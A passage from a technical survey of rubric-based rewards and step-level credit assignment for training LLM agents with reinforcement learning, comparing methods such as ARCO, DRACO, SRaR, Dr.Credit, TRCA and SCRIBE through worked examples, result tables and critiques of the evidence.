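Here $\bar{G}_{b(t)}$ is that average and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. The sum gives a step credit for what it makes possible later. Suppose a batch contains only B and D, $\alpha$ is 1 and the rubric model has learned scores that fit both outcomes exactly:

| Step | Score in B | Score in D | $G_t$ in B | $G_t$ in D | Advantage in B | Advantage in D |
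|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the university | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Search for its founding year | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Submit an answer | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The scores separate D's good searches from its bad answer, but the advantages don't, because the answer's score lowers the advantage of every step before it. The advantages are the same as if the developer had used the outcome reward and subtracted its mean.

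ARCO does avoid penalizing good steps for an earlier bad one. If an agent wastes its first search and then recovers, the low score for that search doesn't enter the sums for later steps. With outcome rewards alone, all of these steps would get the same advantage.

Tian and colleagues' analysis suggests that the search scores carry little information. They checked how often a step from a successful run scored higher than a step from a failed one, where chance would give 50%. This happened 82% to 87% of the time for final answers, depending on the dataset and model, but only 58% to 65% of the time for searches. Search scores shouldn't predict the outcome perfectly, since an agent can search well and then misread a date. But Tian and colleagues also suspect the loss, because it constrains only the total of the step scores and the outcome signal weakens on its way back to early steps.

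### ARCO's results

The main comparison on HotpotQA used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 500 questions, so each question is worth 0.2 points of exact match.

| Training signal | Exact match | Correct answers | Behind ARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCO | 42.8% | 214 | – |
| R1-Searcher (outcome only) | 41.0% | 205 | 9 |
| Search-R1 (outcome only) | 39.4% | 197 | 17 |
| AgentPRM (the method of Xi and colleagues) | 38.6% | 193 | 21 |
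| Rubrics as Rewards | 38.0% | 190 | 24 |
| ARCO with three fixed criteria | 38.0% | 190 | 24 |

A lead of nine questions is weak evidence. If exactly one of ARCO and R1-Searcher was right on each of 60 questions, and each was equally likely to be the right one, a gap of about eight would be typical. Tian and colleagues also used these 500 questions to choose which saved version of each agent to report, which inflates every score by an unknown amount. ARCO had the highest exact match in all six combinations of three datasets and two models, by 4 to 14 questions, which is better evidence.

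Apart from ARCO, every method in this comparison that graded the process scored below both outcome-only agents, including AgentPRM, Rubrics as Rewards and two methods that score whole trajectories with changing criteria. One of those two, DR Tulu's changing-rubric method, scored 32.2%, below the model's 35.4% before reinforcement learning. Every HotpotQA question has a short answer that a program can check, whereas DR Tulu's rubrics were meant for long reports. On MuSiQue, a harder dataset, Rubrics as Rewards beat both outcome-only agents with the Qwen model (26.6% against 24.8% and 26.0%). Still, process feedback can make an agent worse when a reliable outcome reward is available.

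With three fixed criteria instead of generated ones, the Qwen model answered 24 fewer questions correctly, and the Llama model only 7 fewer. Qwen answered 15 fewer correctly when steps were scored without writing any criteria, so by this measure having no criteria was better than having fixed ones. The number of criteria had no clear effect. Exact match was 41.0% with one criterion, 42.8% with three, 40.6% with seven and 42.4% with nine. The nine criteria covered only about three distinct themes. These differences in exact match are as large as ARCO's lead over R1-Searcher, so some of that lead could be noise from training.

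The rubric model can be small. The 4-billion-parameter agent reached 42.8% when trained with a rubric model of either 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters, and 42.0% with one of 8 billion.

### DRACO: one rubric, traced back to steps

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trained agents without any outcome reward. The agents worked in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, where they wrote code to carry out requests such as paying a friend.

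For each task, the policy makes six attempts. GPT-5.4 proposes criteria from the instruction, adds more after reading each attempt and merges them into one rubric for the group. It marks each attempt as passing or failing each criterion, or marks the criterion as not applicable, and cites the steps responsible. The program then drops criteria that no attempt failed. With $p_i$ passes and $f_i$ failures, the reward for attempt $i$ is

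$$R_i = \frac{p_i - f_i}{p_i + f_i}$$

GRPO turns these rewards into one advantage $A_i$ per attempt, as usual. DRACO then divides that advantage among the steps. The quality of step $j$ is the share of passes among the verdicts that cite it:

$$Q_j = \frac{p_j}{p_j + f_j}$$

A step that no verdict cites gets the average quality of the others. The weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$ if the attempt's advantage is positive or zero, and $1 - Q_j$ if it is negative. Good steps therefore take most of the reinforcement in a better attempt, and bad steps take most of the suppression in a worse one. If step $j$ has $n_j$ tokens and all the steps together have $N$, each token in step $j$ gets

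$$a_j = A_i \cdot \frac{N\,w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

For example, if an attempt has an advantage of +1 and three steps of 50, 100 and 50 tokens, with qualities 1, 0.5 and 0, the weights sum to 1.5 and $N$ is 200. A token in the first step therefore gets $200 \times 1 / (50 \times 1.5) \approx 2.67$.

| Step | Tokens | Quality | Advantage per token | Total for the step | Per token if $A_i$ were −1 |
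|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 2.67 | 133.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 66.7 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.67 |

The total is 200, the same as when GRPO gives all 200 tokens an advantage of 1. Dividing by $n_j$ prevents a step from gaining influence by being long.

On the four criteria for the Tokarev question, B passes all of them and earns a reward of 1. A and D each pass two and fail two, for a reward of 0, and C passes one and fails three, for −0.5. DRACO doesn't weight the criteria, so D's advantage is −0.23, compared with −0.33 under the weighted rubric. D's two searches passed the criteria that cite them, so their weight is 0, while its answer failed both of its criteria and receives the whole penalty. DRACO therefore doesn't penalize D's good searches, unlike GRPO and the ARCO example.

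However, it can't reinforce them. The weights are never negative, so a step's advantage can't have the opposite sign from its trajectory's. This limits the damage from a wrong citation, but it also means a good step in a below-average attempt gets an advantage of zero at best.

An advantage can also be positive when the work was poor. In one logged attempt, the agent failed three of five criteria but still did better than its group's average. DRACO reinforced the attempt's first two steps three times as strongly as its two worst steps. The only evidence for those first two steps was a pass on one broad criterion that cited six of the seven steps. Such thin evidence is normal. The median step has only one citation, so a single verdict sets most step qualities to 0 or 1.

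### Why tracing needed new criteria

Gandhi and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 90 AppWorld tasks with each part of DRACO switched on or off. Before training, GPT-5.4 derived the fixed rubric's 21 criteria from 720 attempts. The average below covers five measures. Four are completed tasks and completed groups of related tasks on each of two AppWorld test sets. The fifth is success in simulated customer service for a bank, which was not part of training.

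| Training signal | Average | Tasks completed, standard AppWorld test |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Outcome reward from AppWorld's own tests | 51.0% | 80.0% |
| Fixed rubric | 52.7% | 81.1% |
| Fixed rubric with step credit | 52.0% | 81.9% |
| Dynamic rubrics | 53.3% | 82.1% |
| Dynamic rubrics with step credit (DRACO) | 55.7% | 85.3% |
| DRACO with the agent's own model as judge | 52.1% | 81.1% |

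Step credit raised the average by 2.4 points with dynamic rubrics and lowered it by 0.7 with the fixed rubric. Each average comes from the last three saved versions of one training run, and Gandhi and colleagues didn't measure how much results vary between runs, so the small drop may be due to chance. The gain is more substantial, but three quarters of it comes from the two measures on the standard AppWorld test, which count the same attempts in different ways.

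This pattern also makes sense because tracing can distinguish between an attempt's steps only if the attempt passed some criteria and failed others. The policy soon passed about 95% of the fixed criteria, so most attempts lacked that mix. Averaged over training, step credit could not distinguish between steps in 76.4% of attempts with the fixed rubric and 48.1% with DRACO's dynamic rubrics.

Specific criteria also point to specific steps. In one task, the agent had to follow the artists of all the indie songs in the user's playlists. DRACO's criteria for it included using only the user's own playlists and removing duplicate artists before following them. A fixed criterion about recovering from errors might concern any step or none. About 84% of DRACO's distinct criteria applied to a single training task. Only 18 recurred in ten or more tasks, and the fixed rubric already covered their concerns,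 such as protecting secrets and stopping when the work is done.

When all the verdicts on an attempt agree, DRACO's formula gives each step the same total credit, so the three steps above would get 1.33, 0.67 and 1.33 per token. This is slightly different from plain GRPO, which would give each token 1, although Gandhi and colleagues write in one passage that the two updates are exactly the same in this case. Some of the benefit of step credit could therefore come from giving long and short steps equal total credit. But this effect was also present with the fixed rubric, where step credit brought no overall gain, so it is unlikely to explain all of the benefit.

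With GPT-5.4 as judge, all four rubric methods beat the outcome reward on average, perhaps partly because the agent learned from a stronger model's verdicts. With the agent's own model as judge, the lead shrinks to 1.1 points. That judge was too lenient, so Gandhi and colleagues asked it three times and counted a criterion as passed only if it passed every time. They also trained a policy on random rewards, and it reached 74.0% on the standard AppWorld test, so 4.6 points of DRACO's 15.9-point gain over the starting model required no information about the agent's work.

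### Comparing a step with the same step elsewhere

Xie and colleagues developed Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR), which keeps the outcome reward and adds a separate advantage for each step. They tested it on mathematics and code, not on agents that use tools. Before training, GPT-5 compares correct and flawed solutions to each problem and writes up to eight rubric items, each describing a useful step, a mistake or an optional insight.

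During training, a judge decides whether each item applies to a solution and names the numbered step that it concerns. Useful steps share a budget of +0.8, mistakes share −1.0 and insights share +1.0. If a rubric has three useful steps and one mistake, completing one of those steps earns about +0.27 and making the mistake costs 1. Adding up the items for step $k$ of solution $i$ gives $d_{k,i}$, and every token in that step gets

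$$\hat{A}_{i,k} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \frac{d_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The first part is the usual GRPO advantage from the outcome, with a small bonus for following the format. The second compares step $k$ with step $k$ of the other solutions to the same problem, where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation over solutions that have a rubric item for that step. If the solution is wrong and its outcome advantage is −1, a step that scores 1.5 standard deviations above the mean gets +0.5. Unlike DRACO, SRaR can reinforce a good step in a failed attempt.

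This comparison assumes that step 2 does roughly the same job in every solution, which is often untrue for agents. Trajectory A starts with a final answer and B starts with a search, and one agent may need three searches to reach the point another reaches in one. For tool use, a developer would have to match steps by purpose or starting state.

Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the results were:

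| Training signal | 8-billion-parameter Qwen | 32-billion-parameter Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| DAPO | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Rubrics as Rewards | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SRaR | 72.5% | 75.8% |

Rubrics as Rewards used the same rubrics and judge as SRaR here, so the gap between them is a fairly direct test of assigning verdicts to steps. The gain also depends on the judge. With two other judges, SRaR's 8-billion-parameter average fell to 70.9% and 71.0%, which removes nearly half of its 3.6-point gain over Rubrics as Rewards.

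Without normalisation to compare steps across solutions, the average fell to 56.8% and the model ended up writing solutions with only one step. Combining the rubric and outcome into one reward before normalising lowered the average by only 0.5 points.

Xie and colleagues report that, with the smaller model, SRaR helps more on problems with longer solutions, with a correlation of 0.91 across the six benchmarks. But with the larger model, the gain over Rubrics as Rewards was 6.6 points on Minerva, which has the shortest solutions, and only 0.8 points on the 2025 AIME competition, which has the longest.

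They also found that, in one pass through that AIME competition, every step was correct in all of SRaR's correct answers, while two of the twelve correct answers from Rubrics as Rewards contained at least one incorrect step. With only 30 problems, a difference of two answers is too small to show that the reasoning became more reliable. There is better evidence that the model looped less, since the share of attempts in which it kept rewriting or repeating its work fell from 48.1% to 26.5% over 960 attempts at the same problems.

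### Crediting new evidence

Open-ended research may have no correct answer, but an agent's searches still have to find the information its report needs. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one rubric per query to grade both the report and the search for evidence. The agent has two tools, one that searches the web and one that opens pages.

For each criterion, the method keeps a list of the supporting points found so far. When the agent opens a page, a judge compares the page with these lists and gives each criterion 0 for nothing new, 0.2 for partial new support or 0.5 for valuable new evidence. The total credit for a turn is capped at 1. The judge then adds the new points to the lists, so a later page with the same facts gets no credit.

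A search gets the credit of any pages it returned that the agent later opened. It also gets 0.1 for each criterion supported by a short extract from an unopened result, and its total is again capped at 1. The method traces pages to searches by web address, so the judge doesn't have to guess which search led to which evidence.

The method standardises these credits across all research turns in the group and adds them to the outcome advantage. The final report gets only the outcome advantage. Suppose the group's average credit is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an agent answering the Tokarev question writes a poor report with an outcome advantage of −0.5:

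| Turn | Credit | Process advantage | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for Tokarev and later opens a useful result | 0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Opens the page that names his university | 0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Opens another page with the same fact | 0 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Writes the report | – | – | −0.5 |

The useful search gets a positive advantage even though the report was poor. If the agent later misread a date, its evidence credits would stay the same, because the judge grades what the pages contain. The method is less effective at penalizing a lucky guess. An agent that answers immediately has no research turns to grade, so only the report's reward, which includes a citation score, can penalize it.

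With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, Dr.Credit averaged 61.7 over four research benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for GRPO with the same starting model, data and outcome reward. DR Tulu's agent, retested with the same tools, scored 55.5. Dr.Credit's agent also needed fewer turns. On the validation set, it scored 67.7 when limited to eight research turns, while the GRPO agent's best score at any tested limit was 66.4, at twelve turns. Total training time was 14.9% lower than GRPO's, even with the extra judging, partly because runs were shorter.

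Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of the method and averaged the effect over three of the benchmarks. The score fell by 3.0 points without the lists of earlier evidence and by 3.5 without any process credit, so crediting each page in isolation added only about half a point. The score fell by 2.3 points when the research turns received process credit without the outcome advantage.

### New criteria or traced verdicts

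No experiment in these papers' main results compares ARCO with any of the tracing methods, and their tasks and judges differ too much to compare scores. The methods do differ in ways that matter for an agent:

| | ARCO | DRACO | SRaR | Dr.Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a model writes the criteria | At each step | At each update, from the group's attempts | Before training | Before training |
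| What the grader knows about a step | The steps before it, not its result | The whole attempt | The whole solution | What the tool returned and what earlier pages established |
| Needs a reference answer or program check | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Can reinforce a good step in a failed attempt | Yes, mainly after an early mistake | Only if the attempt still beats its group's average | Yes | Yes |

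ARCO's grader scores each step without seeing how it turns out, so it can't penalize a sensible search for being unlucky. A judge that reads the whole attempt may penalize such a search, and Dr.Credit gives it no credit.

ARCO also runs its rubric model at every step, so the extra computation grows with the length of the run. Tracing can use a single judgement of a finished attempt, although Dr.Credit judges each page as well.

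A missing action is hard to trace to a step. Trajectory A fails the criterion about retrieving a passage because it never searched. The judge can blame the guess, which is A's only step. In a long run, it would have to choose the moment when the agent should have searched, and reasonable judges could disagree. ARCO can check for missing evidence at the right moment, since its criteria for a final answer can include whether the agent has enough evidence to stop.

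The experiments isolate the effect of tracing better than that of per-step criteria. DRACO writes rubrics the same way with and without step credit, and adding step credit gained 2.4 points. SRaR uses the same rubrics and judge as Rubrics as Rewards and gained 3.6 points over it. Tian and colleagues compare generated criteria with fixed ones and with none, but they don't test ARCO's criteria with a single score for the whole trajectory. ARCO's advantage over Rubrics as Rewards could therefore come from grading steps, training the grader alongside the agent or using a different judge.

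### Testing whether the blame is right

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that better task results don't prove that the right steps received credit. A policy can improve even when some of the credit is misplaced, and correct credit doesn't always improve it.

It is easy to check whether criteria identify the step they are supposed to grade. Tian and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini three criteria and four actions from the same trajectory and asked which action the criteria belonged to. It chose correctly 42% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In one failure involving two astronauts, the criteria referred to "the missing person's birth date" without naming the person. A developer could fix that by requiring the rubric model to name who or what the agent is looking for. But even when a criterion describes the right step, its score can be wrong.

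For the SRaR paper, two authors also named the responsible steps themselves for 664 rubric items. When they and the judge both named a specific step, their choice matched the judge's 80.7% of the time. The judge repeated its own choice 99.7% of the time, so most of the disagreement did not come from random variation in its answers. Some of the agreement would arise by chance, since solutions from the untrained model had only about five steps. Agreement could easily be lower for AppWorld attempts, which average 15 to 20 turns.

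A stronger test is to change the blamed step. In D, the judge blames the answer of 1940 for failing the criterion about submitting 1755. The developer changes only that answer, to 1755, and has the judge grade the attempt again. The verdict should change to a pass. As a control, the developer rewords the first search without changing its meaning, and the verdict should stay the same. Over a few hundred failed criteria, changing the blamed step should reverse far more verdicts than changing another step from the same attempt.

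Editing the record works for a final answer, but changing an early search also changes what the agent would have read and done next. The developer then has to restore the environment, substitute a better action and let the agent continue several times. If the original step caused the failure, the agent should succeed more often after the replacement than after the original. This takes as much compute as collecting Monte Carlo labels, so it suits a sample of blamed steps better than a whole training run.

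To test whether blaming the right steps matters for training, a developer can train one agent with the judge's citations and another with the same citations shuffled among the steps of each attempt. Both agents get the same trajectory rewards, and their credit varies by about the same amount across steps. If the agent with shuffled citations improves just as much, the gain didn't come from finding the right steps.

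## Reusing a fixed set of rubrics

A developer can also prepare one set of criteria before training and apply it to every query. The per-query medical rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* contain roughly 150,000 criteria in total, far too many for a person to check. A shared rubric can be short enough to read in a few minutes, but its criteria must suit queries that its author has never seen.

### How general a criterion should be

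A criterion can cover a whole domain, a type of task or a skill that recurs across tasks. These invented examples would all apply to the Tokarev question:

| Scope | Criterion | A (guessed right) | D (misread the date) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain: research | The agent retrieved something that supports its answer | Fails | May pass, since the passage contains 1940 |
| Task type: questions that need two lookups | The agent identifies the linking entity, then looks up its property | Fails | Passes |
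| Skill: reading a date from a passage | The date belongs to the event in question, not to a later renaming | Doesn't apply | Fails |
| This query only | Submits 1755 | Passes | Fails |

The skill criterion catches D's mistake without containing the answer. However, it is useless for a question about a person's occupation, so a library of skills needs a way to choose which criteria apply to each step. Criteria for a whole domain need no such selection, but they may be too vague to help. In the ARCO experiments with the Qwen model, for example, using three fixed criteria gave worse results than using none.

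### TRCA: fifteen checks for each benchmark

In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed Transition-wise Rubric Credit Assignment for agents that rarely succeed. They first sampled attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model early in its training on ALFWorld and WebShop. Of these attempts, 96.5% failed. In 85.6% of groups, all eight attempts failed, so outcome rewards would have given the policy no training signal from those groups. If every task had the same 3.5% chance of success, all eight attempts would have failed in only about 75% of groups, so the successes were probably concentrated in a few easier tasks.

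Human annotators and GPT-4o then labelled the actions in failed attempts and found a useful signal in 72.2% of them. This figure includes any action that the environment could parse and execute, even if it achieved nothing. TRCA gives no positive reward for that alone, so it can presumably reward a smaller share of actions.

Before training, GPT-5.6 Sol writes 15 yes/no checks for each benchmark, five in each of three categories:

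- **Evidence** checks look for newly revealed information that is relevant to the task, such as the location of an object.
- **Execution** checks look for required operations that the agent has completed, such as picking the object up.
- **Invalidity** checks look for malformed, rejected or repeated actions.

The checks contain blanks that a program fills in from the task instruction. If the task is to put two pencils in a drawer, the program extracts the object, the quantity and the destination. One Evidence check then searches the environment's text for the word "pencil" followed by an identifying number. Ordinary code applies all the checks during training, with no calls to a judge.

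### One reward for every satisfied item, one for new items only

TRCA calculates two rewards for each step. The foundational reward counts every item that the step satisfies:

$$r^F_t = \frac{b_{\text{ev}}\,e_t + b_{\text{ex}}\,x_t - b_{\text{inv}}\,v_t}{5}$$

Here $e_t$, $x_t$ and $v_t$ are the numbers of Evidence, Execution and Invalidity items satisfied at step $t$. Each $b$ is the category's budget, which is divided by its five items. The breakthrough reward counts only positive items that no earlier step in the attempt has satisfied, written $e'_t$ and $x'_t$:

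$$r^B_t = \frac{b_{\text{ev}}\,e'_t + b_{\text{ex}}\,x'_t}{5}$$

The combined reward is $(1-\lambda)\,r^F_t + \lambda\,r^B_t$, with $\lambda$ set to 0.8. Suppose each budget is 1 and, for simplicity, each step satisfies one item:

| Step | Item satisfied | Foundational | Breakthrough | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for Tokarev's university | A result mentions the person in the question (Evidence) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
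| Searches for it again in different words and finds another passage with the same fact | The same Evidence item | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Searches for the founding year | A passage states the requested fact (Execution) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Repeating the useful search therefore earns a fifth as much as the original search. If the agent had repeated the query word for word, it would also have triggered an Invalidity item, which would have reduced the foundational reward to 0. The breakthrough rewards in one attempt cannot total more than the two positive budgets, but foundational rewards can keep accumulating.

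For each step, TRCA adds up the combined rewards from that step to the end, including the outcome, and gives later rewards less weight. It compares this total with the totals for other steps taken in similar situations and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage.

TRCA can credit D's good searches when every attempt in the group fails, but not when the group includes B, which made the same searches and succeeded. In a group of only C and D, which both failed, the outcome advantage is zero. D's first search still earned some reward, while C's guess triggered an Invalidity item for answering without evidence. If the program treats the two starting points as the same situation, D's search gets a positive advantage and C's guess a negative one. In a group of B and D, B's total includes the reward for its success, so D's first search gets a negative advantage even though it is identical to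 B's.

### TRCA's results

The table compares TRCA with two methods that also credit steps but use no rubric. GiGPO compares steps taken from the same state. GraphGPO builds a graph of the states the agent visited and credits steps by their relation to successful endings. The figures are success rates averaged over three random seeds.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 7B model |
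|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 71.4% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GraphGPO | 91.7% | 75.5% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| TRCA | 92.0% | 78.4% | 94.5% | 83.8% |

On ALFWorld, TRCA leads GraphGPO by 0.3 and 1.2 points, less than the variation between seeds. Its leads of 2.9 and 3.5 points on WebShop are more convincing. The comparison with GiGPO comes closest to isolating the rubric's effect, because TRCA borrows GiGPO's way of comparing steps, but it also uses a looser definition of a matching state.

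These scores are hard to compare with those in other papers. For example, GRPO scored 71.4% on WebShop with the smaller model, whereas Liu, Zhu and colleagues quoted 56.8% for a model of the same size.

On seven sets of search questions, TRCA averaged 45.4% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 48.4% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 43.5% and 47.3% for the best competing method. Only the ALFWorld and WebShop experiments were repeated with different random seeds, so chance could account for much of TRCA's lead on the search questions.

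Removing the breakthrough reward lowered performance more than removing the foundational reward, but both helped. Using the breakthrough reward alone lowered the smaller model's ALFWorld score from 92.0% to 88.3%.

### When a program can replace the judge

Automatic matching suits ALFWorld because the environment describes everything in a fixed format. It gives each object a name and number, lists the permitted actions and confirms each change. WebShop shows product attributes, selected options and prices in labelled fields, so a program can check whether a price is below $50 without interpreting any prose.

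One Evidence item in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' search library requires a passage to explicitly state the relevant relation. Another tests whether new evidence "reduces ambiguity among candidate answers". Search results are ordinary text, so a simple rule could find passages containing the words "Tokarev" and "professor", but it would also accept a passage about a different Professor Tokarev. The Tokarev question also doesn't name the university, so a program that fills in the blanks from the question alone can't determine which university the second search should mention.

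The search library also fits its environment poorly. Four of its ten positive items involve opening a result or reading a passage, but the search agent's prompt allows only searching and answering. If training used that prompt, the agent could not satisfy those four items as written. The available reward would then be smaller, because each category's budget is divided among all five of its items. The other items could still help, but the mismatch makes the results on search tasks weaker evidence for the library as published.

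Checks give no grade when they find no clear evidence, which limits false rewards but leaves many steps ungraded when feedback is irregular. For example, a customer might confirm a refund in many different ways, so the developer of a customer service agent could run checks on database changes and have a judge grade the conversation.

### SCRIBE: matching work to a library of skills

*SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) gives a judge a checklist for the skill it is grading. Before training, a language model splits recorded solutions into subgoals and names the main skill each subgoal needs. A clustering algorithm groups similar subgoals, and each group becomes a "skill prototype". The prototype describes when the skill applies, how to carry it out, how to score it from 0 to 3 and which mistakes to look for.

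One prototype covers drawing a conclusion from a bound. If a calculation shows that a whole number is less than 44.75, the solution should conclude that it is at most 44. The prototype lists omitting this step as a trap, which limits the score to 2. A prototype for reading dates could include the trap of confusing a founding with a renaming, which would catch D's mistake.

The first library had 418 prototypes for mathematics and 472 for tool use. During training, a small model called a router splits each attempt into subgoals and chooses a prototype for each. GPT-5-mini then scores the subgoals. The router chose the expected prototype 98.6% of the time on held-out examples, but a language model, rather than people, set the expected choices.

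The library isn't strictly fixed, because the program reclusters the accumulated attempts every 1,000 training steps. SCRIBE averages the subgoal scores and combines them with the outcome into one reward for the attempt. D's good searches would raise that reward, but the searches and the misread date would still get the same advantage.

The main baseline used the same judge to score individual steps without the skill library. These results are for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over eight runs:

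| Training signal | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | BFCL (tool use) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 43.3% | 33.0% |
| Same judge without the library | 51.7% | 44.6% |
| SCRIBE, 10% weight on process scores | 51.7% | 33.3% |
| SCRIBE, 30% weight | 63.3% | 51.3% |
| SCRIBE, 50% weight | 51.7% | 36.1% |
| SCRIBE, 70% weight | 33.4% | 29.9% |

The main reported result uses the 30% weight. At the other three weights, SCRIBE did no better than the baseline on mathematics and worse on tool use. Jiang and Ferraro varied the weight for SCRIBE but not for the baseline, so the comparison favours SCRIBE. The baseline also graded steps, while SCRIBE graded subgoals, so grading larger units could explain part of the gain. The results show that skill checklists can help, but not that they help reliably.

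### Distilling criteria from comparisons

A developer can also derive shared criteria from pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called Auto-Rubric. For each pair, a language model proposes criteria that explain the preference. A judge uses them to choose between the two responses, and if it picks the wrong one, the language model revises the criteria.

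The accumulated criteria overlap, so the program selects a smaller set using the coding rate, a measure of how much distinct meaning the set covers:

$$\mathcal{C} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}E^{\top}E\right)$$

Each column of $E$ is a vector that represents the meaning of one criterion, $|R|$ is the number of criteria, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. With vectors of length 1 and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$, one criterion has a coding rate of 0.55. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.55, while an unrelated criterion raises it to 0.69. The program keeps adding the criterion that raises the rate most until the gain becomes too small. The coding rate measures only how different the criteria are, so an unusual but unimportant criterion can displace a useful one that resembles another.

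The method produced about 60 criteria from 70 pairs, and a final step grouped them under five headings. With these criteria, Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on RewardBench2, a test of choosing the best response. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.20%. But Qwen3-8B scored only 6.5 points lower without the criteria, so most of its score came from abilities it already had. The benchmark also tests judgments of whole responses, not agent steps. A developer could apply the method to agents by comparing trajectories, such as B with D.

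*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar idea to multimodal generation. A language model merges verified criteria from individual examples into one hierarchical rubric, which then supplies the training reward.

### Reusing criteria or reusing the instructions for writing them

Some methods reuse a procedure for writing criteria, not the criteria themselves. In *R3* (2025), for instance, a model uses templates for different types of task to write a new rubric for each example. ARCO and DRACO also keep their instructions for writing criteria fixed while the criteria change.

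When the criteria stay fixed, a developer can test each one before training and track how often the agent passes it. A fixed procedure that writes new rubrics for each query can adapt to the query's details, but it requires more calls to a language model, and each new rubric can contain new errors. TRCA's fixed checks with blanks are a compromise, since a program can fill the blanks with words such as "pencil" or "drawer".

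### A test of transfer to a different retrieval depth

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite questions as search queries. They derived four criteria from about 100 rewrites graded by experts. Under these criteria, a good rewrite preserves what the user wants to know, keeps the important names and dates, adds useful detail and is a clean single-line query. A judge scores each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion. The reward combines the weighted scores with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer.

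The automatic part depends on how many search results it examines, but the rubric doesn't. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained some models with the top 10 results and tested whether the answer appeared in the top 3. The table compares them with models trained for the top 3 from the start:

| Training reward | Recall in top 3, trained on top 3 | Recall in top 3, trained on top 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
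| Retrieval only | 71.94% | 68.98% | −2.96 |
| 15% rubric | 74.00% | 73.58% | −0.42 |
| 30% rubric | 73.62% | 73.56% | −0.06 |
| 45% rubric | 73.92% | 73.63% | −0.29 |

Searching with the original question gave 71.91%, so after the change in depth, the retrieval-only model did worse than no rewriting. The advantage of the rubrics didn't hold in the other direction. When models trained on the top 3 were tested on the top 10, recall fell by 0.81 to 1.07 points with rubrics and by 1.06 without them.

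Each figure comes from one training run, so another run could give a different result. With 9,000 test questions, sampling error is about half a point per score, so the fall of 2.96 is unlikely to come from the choice of questions alone. The test supports the claim that criteria about the query itself depend less on the retrieval cutoff, but it kept the same dataset and search system, so it doesn't show that these criteria would work in another domain.

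### Signs that a fixed rubric is failing

The agent may master most of the criteria in a fixed rubric, as happened with DRACO's, and the verdicts on those criteria then no longer distinguish between the attempts in a group. TRCA's items still have some effect after the agent masters them, because TRCA's discounting favours attempts that satisfy them sooner.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that a criterion's fixed weight doesn't show how well it separates the current attempts. They use a model from educational testing, whose standard form gives the chance that a response of quality $q$ passes a criterion as

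$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(q-b)}}$$

where $b$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. Take $a = 2$ and let quality rise from 0 to 1. With a difficulty of 0.5, the chance of passing rises from 27% to 73%, so the verdict is informative. With a difficulty of −2, it rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Using this model to calculate rewards raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average criterion score by 1.7 points over GRPO, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science.

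An average score can hide which criteria the agent has mastered. When *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on rubrics written by experts, criteria about style and format improved most, while some about facts and content remained unresolved. Developers should therefore track the pass rate for each criterion.

A fixed rubric can also miss new kinds of error. TRCA's search library has an Execution item for submitting a well-formed answer after finding relevant evidence. D's answer of 1940 satisfies this item, so it earns credit despite the misread date, and only the outcome counts against it. A growing number of attempts that pass most criteria but fail the task is a sign of this problem, and reading a sample of them can show which errors the rubric misses.

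*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that criteria a model writes from its general knowledge can be well formed but have little connection to how attempts at a task fail. Criteria drawn from recorded attempts partly avoid this problem, but they still become outdated as the agent changes. SCRIBE repeats its clustering during training, which added a net 6 skills for mathematics and 31 for tool use. ARBOR revises a shared store of rubrics while the agent trains.

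A shared criterion may also be worded too generally to decide a case. The prompt that Zhang, Feng and colleagues use would require a per-query criterion to state the founding year, which a shared criterion can't do. Instead of "the date is correct", the shared criterion could be worded as "the submitted date is the one the passage gives for the founding", which the judge can check against the passage in the trajectory.

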